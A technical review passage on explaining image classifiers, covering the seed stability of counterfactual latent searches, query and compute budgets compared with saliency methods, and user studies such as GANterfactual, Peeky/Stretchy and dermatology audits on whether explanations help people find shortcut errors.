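The raters were graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each saw plain gradient maps for ten images from Fashion-MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10, once for each kind of training, without knowing which network had produced which map. They clearly preferred the steadier maps, although the best average rating, 3.33, was only slightly above the middle of the scale. The blur barely increased their trust. Some raters praised the maps from the blurred network for matching the object better, a judgement about what a map ought to show. They also said they trusted the adversarially trained networks' classifications more, even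 though those networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on the same datasets.

### Repeating a latent search

Two runs of a latent search can disagree because one search went badly or because the image has more than one counterfactual. For the handwritten nine that became a four when its loop opened, ABELE also returned a seven, made by thinning the lower part. If one run had returned the four and another the seven, both results would have been valid.

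A repeated-seed test should therefore record what each run changed as well as how much the results differ:

1. Choose at least 30 images, including some that the classifier is unsure about. Keep the classifier, the generator and all settings fixed.
2. Run the search on each image with ten different seeds. Count the runs that fail to reach the target label, and report them separately.
3. Submit every final image to the classifier, and record its score and its distance from the reconstruction.
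4. Subtract the reconstruction from each successful image to get the change. For every pair of runs, measure the distance between the two changes and divide it by their average size.
5. Have someone who has not seen the seeds name the main attribute that each run changed. Calculate the share of successful runs that changed the most common one.

The value in step 4 is 0 if two runs made the same change, and about 1.4 (the square root of 2) if their changes are equally large but have nothing in common. Ten successful runs give 45 pairs for each image, so the average is fairly informative.

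Suppose that ten runs on one pneumonia X-ray, all aiming for "healthy", give these results:

| Main change | Runs | Distance from the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Less haze | 6 | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| No chest tube | 2 | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Smaller heart | 1 | 0.35 |
| Label did not change | 1 | – |

Six of the nine successful runs cleared the haze. Removing the tube also flipped the label with about as small a change, so it looks like a second explanation. An auditor who saw only the most common result would miss the tube's effect, which may be the classifier's worst fault. Shrinking the heart took about three times the distance, which suggests a poor search. Restarting the search from that image's latent code would help check this. If it then finds an image with the target label that is much closer to the original, the first run stopped too early.

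Nine runs are too few to judge stability for one X-ray, since the true share of runs that agree could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 93%. Averaging that share over all the images gives a better estimate for the method. A low average is a problem if the distances vary widely, but if they are all similarly short, the user should show one image for each kind of change.

These runs can also be used to test the effect of noise. The user repeats the search with several seeds on a slightly noisy copy of the X-ray, then compares how much the results differ between the two images with how much they differ between runs on the same image. If runs on the same image differ by 0.50 on average and runs on different images differ by 0.55, the noise had little effect. With only one run per image, the user could mistake the variation between seeds for an effect of the noise.

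Some searches, such as Latent Shift, involve no randomness once the generator is trained. Their results can still depend on the random numbers used to train the generator, and testing this requires training a second generator.

There is little published evidence on how random seeds affect these explanations. Guidotti and colleagues report no repeated runs for ABELE on an unchanged image, although its search is random. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterfactual method, separate from CLEAR, that uses the classifier's gradients and begins by mixing the image with 40% random noise. Reducing the noise to 20% raised the average number of facial attributes changed in a test on smiles from 1.22 to 3.16. The main results don't show how much the edits vary between random draws at 40% noise. FiRe flipped 99.9% of the labels in that test, but it could do so while giving a different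 explanation for the same face on every run.

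## Counting the cost: queries, computing time and the generator

The stability test requires ten random searches on each of 30 images, or 300 searches in total. At published speeds, these would take under a minute with one small generator and about eight hours with some diffusion methods. Most of that difference comes from the generator, so an estimate of computing time that counts only classifier queries can be badly wrong.

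### What to count

The total time is a set-up cost plus a cost for every image:

$$T = S + N\,(q\,t_q + b\,t_b + g\,t_g)$$

Here $S$ is the time for set-up, such as training a generator, and $N$ is the number of images. For each image, $q$ is the number of classifier queries, $b$ the number of backward passes and $g$ the number of generator passes. Each $t$ is the time one query or pass of that type takes. Reporting the three counts separately lets other users substitute the times for their own hardware. Someone who pays for access to a classifier also needs $q$ by itself, because the provider charges only for queries.

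Grad-CAM needs one query and one backward pass, which can stop at the last convolutional layer. Integrated Gradients needs a query and a backward pass for every step along its path, and SmoothGrad needs both for every noisy copy of the image. A latent search that uses only the classifier's outputs needs one generator pass and one query per candidate. If the search uses the classifier's gradient, each step also needs a backward pass through both the classifier and the generator.

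Training the generator can take far longer than everything else. If it takes 48 hours, that adds 173 seconds per image over 1,000 images, but only 0.17 seconds per image over a million. Cohen and colleagues could use one generator for three classifiers, whereas users of StylEx and medXGAN have to train a new one for each classifier. With a ready-made generator, the only set-up time is spent checking its reconstructions.

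### Two searches in the same latent space

Barbalau and colleagues timed their evolutionary search against gradient descent in the same latent space. They ran each method 1,000 times on a single NVIDIA RTX 2080 graphics card, stopping each run when the classifier gave the target expression a probability above 95%.

| Search | Successful runs | Average queries | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 955 | 378 | 3.77 s |
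| Evolutionary search without momentum | 1,000 | 323 | 0.14 s |
| Evolutionary search with momentum | 1,000 | 263 | 0.12 s |

The evolutionary search with momentum was 31 times as fast as gradient descent, although gradient descent used only 1.4 times as many queries. Each query therefore took about 22 times as long with gradient descent (10 milliseconds) as with the evolutionary search (less than half a millisecond). Barbalau and colleagues say their search takes less time per query because it submits candidates in batches and skips backpropagation.

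Batching probably contributes more to the speedup than skipping the backward pass. A backward pass usually takes one to two times as long as a forward pass, so skipping it should cut the time by a factor of two or three, which leaves a factor of roughly 7 to 11 for batching. Gradient descent has to finish each of its 378 steps before starting the next, while the evolutionary search runs its 263 queries in about ten batched rounds.

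This advantage would shrink in a large job, because someone with 1,000 images to explain could run dozens of gradient searches in parallel and use the graphics card just as fully. The published times are most relevant to a person waiting for one result.

The table compares two latent searches and gives no computing time for a saliency map, but it allows a rough estimate. Each gradient step took about 10 milliseconds and included forward and backward passes through both networks. Grad-CAM on the same classifier needs only part of that work, so it would probably take less than 10 milliseconds, compared with 120 for the faster search.

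The number of queries also depends on the settings. When Barbalau and colleagues kept 5 codes in each round instead of 10, the average fell from 263 to 167, and when they kept 30 it rose to 640. Making one mutated copy of each code instead of two reduced the average to 183. The search took 237 queries with a momentum rate of 0.7 but 408 with a rate of 0.9, which was worse than using no momentum.

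The published pseudocode rescores the ten surviving codes in every round, although a classifier normally gives the same image the same score. Storing those scores would also avoid 10 of the 30 queries in each round, without making the search worse.

### A budget for 1,000 images

The next table uses these averages to estimate the computation needed to explain 1,000 images. It leaves out generator training and the initial encoding of each image.

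| Method | Queries | Backward passes | Generator passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Gradient search in the latent space | 378,000 | 378,000 | 378,000 |
| Evolutionary search | 263,000 | 0 | 263,000 |
| Evolutionary search, 100 denoising steps per candidate | 263,000 | 0 | 26,300,000 |
| Learned direction, 128 points per image, 100 denoising steps | 136,000 | 0 | 13,600,000 |
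| Learned direction, 7 points per image, 100 denoising steps | 15,000 | 0 | 1,500,000 |

The figure of 263 queries per image comes from the search for exemplars, so it is only a placeholder for a counterfactual search. Continuing for 20 rounds after the label flips, to find a closer image, would add 400 queries even with stored scores. A search that stops just past a probability of 50%, however, has to raise the probability less than one that needs 95%.

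A diffusion model needs many passes to generate each candidate. If each candidate takes 100 denoising steps, the search still makes 263,000 classifier queries but needs 26.3 million generator passes, so making the classifier faster would hardly change the total time.

A learned direction replaces most of the search. The last two rows assume 8,000 queries to train Sobieski and Biecek's proxy, which then supplies one direction for all the images. With 128 further queries per image, the method's total falls below that of the evolutionary search at the 60th image. If repeatedly halving the interval works, seven queries per image are enough, and this happens at the 32nd image.

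For a single image, a user with a large graphics card and no query fees may get a quicker answer by testing all 128 points at once than by halving the interval. Sobieski and Biecek process the whole line search as one batch, whereas halving takes seven rounds in sequence, each with its own 100 denoising steps. For 1,000 images, halving should be faster because the user can process many images together.

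### Saliency maps with the same access

Grad-CAM uses the fewest resources of the methods compared here, but it requires white-box access. An auditor who can only submit images has to compare latent search with saliency maps that also need only queries.

The most direct way to get a gradient map from queries is by finite differences, changing the numbers in the image one at a time. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image contains 150,528 numbers, so one map takes 150,529 queries, including one for the unaltered image.

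Random noise can test all the numbers at once. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, add noise $z_i$ to $n$ copies of the image, multiply each noise pattern by the score of its copy, and average:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x + z_i)\, z_i, \qquad z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

A pixel gets a positive value if the score tends to be higher when that pixel is brighter. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, the expected result is the gradient averaged over the noise. SmoothGrad computes the same quantity by backpropagation, so this method is in effect a version of SmoothGrad that needs only queries.

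Estimating the gradient this way introduces a lot of random error. Zhang and colleagues compared their estimates with the true gradient by cosine similarity, which is 100% for maps that differ only in overall scale and close to zero for unrelated ones:

| Noisy copies | Similarity to the true gradient |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 7.8% |
| 10,000 | 11.4% |
| 100,000 | 20.5% |

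The estimate could hardly be accurate with so few copies. For a linear classifier with $d$ inputs, $n$ random noise patterns give a similarity of at most about $\sqrt{n/(n+d)}$, which is 25% for 10,000 patterns and 150,528 inputs. The measured value is even lower, partly because the noise also smooths the gradient.

Another reason is that the formula multiplies the noise by the whole score. Suppose the original image scores 0.90, and adding a noise pattern raises the score to 0.91 while subtracting it lowers the score to 0.89. Only the change of 0.01 is useful, but the formula weights the noise by about 0.9 each time, and the constant 0.90 cancels only on average. Submitting both versions and taking half the difference between their scores removes that constant immediately.

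Zhang and colleagues reduce the error by adding noise to one small block of the image at a time. With blocks at 10% of the image's size, the similarity rose to 38.5%, compared with 14.8% for blocks at 50%. However, their proof that blocks reduce the error assumes that each pixel receives noise as often as it would without blocks, which takes ten times as many queries if a block covers a tenth of the image. With an equal number of queries, the same calculation shows no reduction, so some of the measured improvement may come from extra queries.

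Cai and Wunder (2023), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, present a method called GEEX that reduces the number of unknowns instead. It uses 5,000 queries per image and submits each noise pattern in positive and negative versions. For ImageNet photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, one variant draws the noise on an 80 by 80 grid and enlarges it, as RISE does with its masks. If each colour has its own grid, the number of unknowns falls from 268,203 to 19,200. By the formula for a linear classifier, 2,500 pairs would give a similarity of about 34% to the coarser gradient, compared with 10% for the full one.

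Cai and Wunder tested the maps by deletion and measured the average relative fall in the classifier's confidence, where higher is better:

| Order of deletion on ImageNet | Needs gradients | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 0.838 |
| LIME | No | 0.868 |
| RISE | No | 0.888 |
| GEEX, full-size noise | No | 0.903 |
| GEEX integrated along a path | No | 0.921 |
| GEEX, enlarged noise | No | 0.945 |
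| SmoothGrad | Yes | 0.946 |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 0.949 |

The scores look close together because even random deletion reaches 0.838. Above that baseline, GEEX with enlarged noise gains about 99% as much as SmoothGrad, and RISE gains about 46% as much. Enlarging the noise therefore clearly helps on large photographs. On small pictures of clothing, it slightly lowered the score because there was little random error to remove and the map lost detail.

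The version integrated along a path probably needs far more queries. As its formula is written, each step needs its own 5,000, so a path of 50 steps would take 250,000. This version still scored worse than the simpler one with enlarged noise. Cai and Wunder explain that multiplying the estimated gradient by the pixel values amplifies its errors.

A good deletion score also doesn't show that the estimated gradient is accurate. Lower scores are better, and on ResNet-18, a common image network, Zhang and colleagues got 10.3 for Integrated Gradients with estimated gradients and 11.9 with true ones. Smoothing by the noise may explain part of this difference, but the estimated version of SmoothGrad also did better than the original, at 12.4 compared with 13.9. The estimated maps may be useful, but the low similarities are a reason not to call them the classifier's gradient.

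Latent search reduces the number of queries in much the same way as enlarging the noise does, because a latent code of 512 numbers has far fewer unknowns than an image.

### Query limits and fees

A query limit can change which method is cheapest. Suppose that a commercial service charges $1 per 1,000 images and accepts ten images a second. These are invented terms, and a real service's current price list and limits should replace them. Explaining 1,000 images would then cost:

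| Method | Queries per image | Fee | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction, halving the interval | 7, plus 8,000 once | $15 | 25 minutes |
| Learned direction, 128 points | 128, plus 8,000 once | $136 | 3.8 hours |
| Occlusion on a 14 by 14 grid | 197 | $197 | 5.5 hours |
| Evolutionary search | 263 | $263 | 7.3 hours |
| GEEX | 5,000 | $5,000 | 5.8 days |
| RISE with 8,000 masks | 8,000 | $8,000 | 9.3 days |
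| Finite differences | 150,529 | $150,529 | 174 days |

When both methods can only query the classifier, latent search needs about as many queries as a coarse occlusion map and far fewer than a detailed one. With white-box access, by contrast, the search needs hundreds of times as many classifier passes as Grad-CAM. Query fees do not cover the generator, which the auditor has to run at their own expense.

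The limit of ten images a second also removes the benefit of batching. One evolutionary search would take 26 seconds instead of the published 0.12 seconds, almost all of it spent waiting for the service. Storing scores and keeping fewer surviving codes would therefore save more time than a faster graphics card.

What the service returns also matters. If it rounds scores to two decimal places, faint noise will often leave the score unchanged, and the gradient can't be estimated from those queries. A service that returns only labels is harder still. When Zhang and colleagues attacked Google's Vision API, they treated its output as a label without a score and instead used the distance between the returned label and the correct one in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. They limited themselves to 10,000 queries, enough for one RISE map with 8,000 masks but not for finite differences.

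A service may update its classifier during a job that lasts several days, and then the first and last explanations would describe different classifiers. Resubmitting the same few images every hour would reveal most such changes and cost very little.

### Run times of diffusion-based methods

Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, measured how many counterfactual images five diffusion methods make per second on an NVIDIA A100 with 80 GB of memory. Four of them (DiME, ACE, FastDiME and SCE) follow gradients. The fifth is their own method, DiDAE, which avoids a separate search for each image:

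1. Encode the image with a large, ready-made network such as CLIP.
2. Use a linear model, fitted in advance to imitate the classifier, to predict the classifier's output from this code.
3. Choose one direction from a prepared set, and move the code along it until the linear model's output has the same size but the opposite sign.
4. Decode the new code with a diffusion autoencoder.

Step 3 needs only one division. If the linear model's output is 3 and moving one unit along the direction changes it by 1, the code has to move 6 units to reach −3. If one unit changes the output by only 0.1, the code has to move 60 units, probably into a region that the decoder's training didn't cover. Bender and Morik suspect that such moves account for some of their poor images.

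The table gives their results for a classifier of blond hair in portraits. The third column is the share of images that flipped the prediction of both the classifier and a separately trained copy. The last column is the time per image divided by that share.

| Method | Images per second | Flipped both networks | Seconds per image that flipped both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 0.01 | 20.0% | about 500 |
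| ACE | 0.01 | 26.5% | about 380 |
| SCE | 0.02 | 92.0% | about 54 |
| FastDiME | 1.25 | 12.0% | 6.7 |
| DiDAE | 12.04 | 42.0% | 0.2 |

For 1,000 portraits, DiDAE would take about 83 seconds, FastDiME 13 minutes, SCE 14 hours and DiME or ACE 28 hours. The times for the three slowest methods are rough because the published rates have only one significant digit. SCE processes images twice as fast as DiME, but it produces images that flip both networks about nine times as fast, because far more of its images succeed.

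Bender and Morik say that DiDAE is up to 3,200 times as fast as SCE. That ratio is for simple drawings of a square, where DiDAE made 64.18 images per second. On portraits the ratio is about 600, and DiDAE's images flipped both networks' predictions less than half as often as SCE's. A user who wants one reliable explanation may prefer to wait 50 seconds for SCE, while someone who needs thousands of images to retrain a classifier has good reason to choose DiDAE.

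Bender and Morik also measured these rates on the largest batch that fitted in memory, dividing the number of images by the time. Twelve images per second could mean that 120 images arrive together after ten seconds, so a doctor cannot tell from the rate how long one explanation takes. The rate also excludes the time to train the decoder and fit the linear model.

DiDAE's rate gives a rough estimate of how long an evolutionary search would take with a diffusion autoencoder. At 12 candidates per second, decoding 263 candidates would take about 22 seconds per image, or about six hours for 1,000 images. With a small generator, Barbalau and colleagues needed 0.12 seconds per search, though their pictures were much smaller and their graphics card was older.

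A latent flow can also be quite fast with white-box access. Zeng and colleagues report that CLEAR runs 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58.1 times as fast as DiME. They timed 1,000 portraits of 256 by 256 pixels in batches of three on an AMD MI250X. Each of CLEAR's 20 steps needs a pass through the flow, the decoder and the classifier, followed by backward passes. CLEAR therefore queries the classifier fewer times than Integrated Gradients with 50 steps, but it must also run and differentiate a generator at each step.

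The two sets of timings can't be combined into one ranking, because they were made with different batch sizes and graphics cards. FastDiME was about 125 times as fast as DiME in full batches on the A100, but this doesn't show that it is faster than CLEAR. A method that uses little memory per image gains more from full batches than from batches of three. Users could compare FastDiME and CLEAR on their own hardware by timing both on the same 50 images, first one at a time and then in the largest batch that fits in memory.

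## Testing whether the explanation helps a person find an error

A doctor may look at an explanation that is faithful, stable and takes little compute, but still not notice that the classifier relies on a chest tube. Only a test with people can show whether they notice, and its result depends heavily on the task researchers give them.

### Designing the test

The test needs an error with a known cause. The simplest way to create one is to plant a shortcut in the training data, as in the automatic tests of fidelity, and confirm that the classifier uses it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) linked a shortcut to one class, added it to images that the classifier had placed in other classes, and counted how often the classifier's label switched. They treated a classifier as faulty if the label switched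 more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time.

A comparison of saliency maps with counterfactual images could then run as follows:

1. Train one classifier on X-rays in which a printed tag goes with pneumonia, and another on X-rays in which it doesn't. Check that only the first classifier responds to the tag.
2. Randomly assign each participant to one of the classifiers, and to saliency maps, counterfactual images or no explanation. People without an explanation see the same number of X-rays with the classifier's scores.
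3. Ask participants to describe in their own words what the classifier responds to. Use a checklist only afterwards, because an item called "printed tag" would give the shortcut away.
4. Show new X-rays without explanations, and ask which label the classifier will give. Include healthy lungs with a tag and diseased lungs without one.
5. Ask how satisfied participants are and how much they trust the classifier, and report these answers separately.

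The test includes a sound classifier because an explanation may make people suspicious even when nothing is wrong. Suppose 70% of people with saliency maps blame the tag when the classifier uses it, and 50% blame it when the classifier doesn't. Without explanations, the figures are 30% and 5%. The maps more than double the detection rate, but they reduce the difference between the faulty and the sound classifier from 25 percentage points to 20.

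A study with small groups can easily miss a useful effect. If half the participants would find the shortcut without help, the study needs about 90 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%.

People may like an explanation that doesn't help them find errors. The raters who preferred smoothed gradient maps also put more trust in the less accurate networks. Asking people whether a classifier is ready for use has a similar problem. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) found in pilot studies that people considered a classifier fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

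### Counterfactual X-rays against two kinds of map

Mertes and colleagues tested GANterfactual's pneumonia images on people recruited online and analysed answers from 118 of them, only eight of whom had experience in health care. Each person saw counterfactual X-rays, LIME maps or layer-wise relevance maps, and could move a slider to blend the explanation into the original X-ray. The study had no control group without explanations.

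For each of 12 X-rays, participants gave their own diagnosis and then predicted the classifier's. Mertes and colleagues asked for both because people in a pilot study had often assumed that the classifier reasoned as they did. The classifier was wrong on six of the 12, so a participant who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and assumed the classifier agreed would have predicted only half of its labels. Participants then described what they thought the classifier paid attention to. They could earn up to two points, for linking pneumonia to haze and healthy lungs to clarity.

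The table shows the counterfactual group's lead over each other group in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups.

| Measure | Lead over LIME | Lead over layer-wise relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's label | 1.55 | 1.47 |
| Describing what it responds to | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.64 | 0.70 |
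| Trust in the classifier | Not significant | 0.58 |
| Confidence in one's own predictions | 0.74 | 0.78 |

A lead of 1.5 standard deviations is very large. If the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, the average person with counterfactual images did better than about 93% of people with maps. The extra confidence appeared only in predictions that turned out to be correct. The LIME group trusted the classifier about as much as the counterfactual group did but understood it less well, and Mertes and colleagues suggest that its trust may not have been justified.

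The lead in prediction is probably inflated, because participants could see the explanation while they predicted. If the lungs became clearer as the slider moved, the classifier must have labelled the original "pneumonia", so a participant could infer this label without knowing how the classifier would treat a new X-ray. The saliency maps didn't reveal the label in this way. They also couldn't show evidence against a label, because Mertes and colleagues had removed their negative values, which people in the pilot study had found confusing.

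The descriptions are better evidence of understanding, but Mertes and colleagues scored them on the assumption that the classifier used haze, since haze defined the diseased class in the training data. Some people in the map groups instead mentioned the abdomen, the spine or the armpits and earned no points for it. If the classifier relied partly on those areas, these people had read their maps correctly. The researchers would have known the right answer if they had planted a shortcut.

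The study is good evidence that counterfactual images can help non-experts when the sign of disease is a texture. It isn't evidence for a strictly model-agnostic search, because GANterfactual trains its generator with the classifier. The study also didn't test Grad-CAM or plain gradient maps.

### A simple grid of examples

Someone can also try to understand a classifier by looking at many images beside their scores. Sixt and colleagues tested whether explanations help more than this does, using drawings of two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy. The animals differ in the position of their legs, but the researchers also linked the animals' colour and the shape of their blocks to the class. Because the animals are invented, prior knowledge of them could not affect the results.

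Each of the three groups had 80 people. One group saw a grid of 50 images sorted by the classifier's score, and another saw series of counterfactual images. The third group saw concepts, which are patterns that a program finds inside the network and presents as example images with highlighted regions. Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier, so guessing would be right about half the time.

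| Attribute | Correct answer | Example grid | Counterfactual images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | Relevant | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour of the animal | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape of the blocks | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

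Overall, the counterfactual images were not significantly better than the grid, but they did help with colour, the shortcut that the grid group most often missed. Many participants rejected colour because they had seen blue animals of both kinds, so a tutorial should explain that a shortcut may be a tendency rather than a strict rule.

The concept group did worse than guessing on every attribute. Sixt and colleagues had expected this group to struggle, because highlighting a region can't separate an animal's colour from its shape. Saliency maps have the same limitation, but the study didn't show them to any group.

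The counterfactual group made more mistakes about the background. The images changed the background only about a tenth as much as they changed the animal's colour, but 12 participants noticed and concluded that the background was relevant. They arguably had reason to, since changing only the background moved the classifier's raw score by a median of 0.52, compared with 0.58 for the shape of the blocks. Sixt and colleagues counted the background as irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction. Researchers who ask participants about relevance should explain what they mean by it.

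The exclusions may also have favoured the counterfactual images. Sixt and colleagues excluded people whose written answers showed that they had badly misunderstood the task or not taken it seriously. These were 18 of the 80 people in the counterfactual group but only 9 of the 80 in the grid group. If the counterfactual images had confused some of those 18 people, excluding them made the explanation look more helpful than it was.

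This study doesn't test a black-box search either. Its classifier was an invertible network, which can run backwards from its internal features to an image, so the method needed no separate generator. But the method works only on classifiers of this type and requires white-box access.

### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

An auditor usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog breed classifier. They warned only some participants about possible shortcuts.

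Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influence-function rankings, or only the classifier's predictions. TCAV measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. The table gives the median recommendation, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
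|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only TCAV led people to reject the faulty classifier, and only when they had been given a warning. The SmoothGrad maps may have helped a little, since the median rating fell from 4 for the sound classifier to 3 for the faulty one, but a 3 is neutral and unlikely to stop a hospital from using the classifier. Judging by the pilot studies of Sixt and colleagues, some participants may also have noticed the shortcut and recommended the classifier anyway.

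Gradient maps also highlight features that the classifier ignores. Adebayo and colleagues added a hospital tag to X-rays of hands and compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Plain gradient maps scored 0.65 for a classifier that used the tag and 0.56 for one that ignored it. On photographs of dogs, the scores were 0.71 and 0.76, so the tag stood out slightly more when it had no effect. A person who sees a tag highlighted on a map should therefore remove the tag and run the classifier again before concluding that the classifier relies on it.

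When the shortcut was a blurred background, the score on hand X-rays was only 0.21, even for the classifier that used it. A saliency map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, so maps of untagged X-rays don't help an auditor find that shortcut. A counterfactual image could add the tag to an untagged X-ray, which may be its greatest advantage in a search for unknown shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test generated images, so their study doesn't show whether people would notice the added tag.

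*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanations can reveal unknown shortcuts. But the score it proposes is automatic, and a person may miss information that a program can detect in a map.

### What dermatologists saw in generated images

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. They used an improved version of Progressive Exaggeration to make two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier considered benign and one it considered malignant. Comparing these two versions with each other prevents people from attributing to the classifier changes that the generator makes to every image.

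Two dermatologists independently reviewed thousands of these images without knowing which version was which. They chose the version that looked more like melanoma and listed every attribute that differed. DeGrave and colleagues then counted how often each attribute appeared and whether it was more common in the malignant or the benign versions.

Darker pigment in the mole was the most frequent difference for all five classifiers, and dermatologists also consider it a warning sign. But the classifiers also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. The Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), an account from the university where several of the researchers worked, adds that pinkness in the surrounding skin or hair in the image influenced at least one classifier. Darker images and cooler colours also influenced one.

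A heat map could not have identified these features. Colour balance has no particular location to highlight, and neither does the sepia tone that LIME cannot explain. If a map highlighted the skin around a mole, the classifier could be responding to pinkness, texture or hairs.

The audit doesn't measure how much better the generated images are than heat maps, because no dermatologists did the same task with heat maps. Its counts are also only a rough guide to importance, because, as DeGrave and colleagues point out, a change too faint for a dermatologist to notice can still have a large effect on the classifier. Anyone with black-box access can easily check the colour-balance result by shifting the colours of real photographs and resubmitting them.

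DeGrave and colleagues needed far more than black-box access. They trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. Developers of other well-known classifiers declined to share their weights, so the audit could not include them. A search that needs only queries would be most valuable in such cases, if the developers allowed queries.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

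No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested people on the same task with both saliency maps and counterfactual images from a black-box search, though recent work covers parts of the question.

In *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025), 24 people explored explanations of a bird classifier, including heat maps. In one version, participants could edit six parts of the bird and watch the prediction and the explanation change. Half of them found this overwhelming, and in 61 of 72 trials people changed one part at a time and restored it before trying the next. Editing helped six people correct a misunderstanding about the explanation. The explanations were mock-ups and the tasks did not involve finding errors, so the study is more useful as a reason to present one change at a time than as evidence about whether explanations help people find errors.

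*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) compared saliency maps with line drawings that emphasise the features behind a prediction. They report that people interpreted the drawings of facial expressions faster, and that drawings of skin lesions gave non-experts better support for diagnosis. But the method draws each sketch to fit the predicted label and concepts that people already use, so a sketch of a lesion could look sensible even if the classifier had relied on a ruler at the edge of the photograph.

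Researchers still use GANterfactual as a baseline. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) compares its own method with GANterfactual and a diffusion method called MoPaDi, but all of these methods make counterfactual images, so the comparison includes no saliency maps.

The missing study would not be especially expensive. Sixt and colleagues estimate that repeating both of their studies, including the main one with three groups of 80 people, would cost about £2,500.
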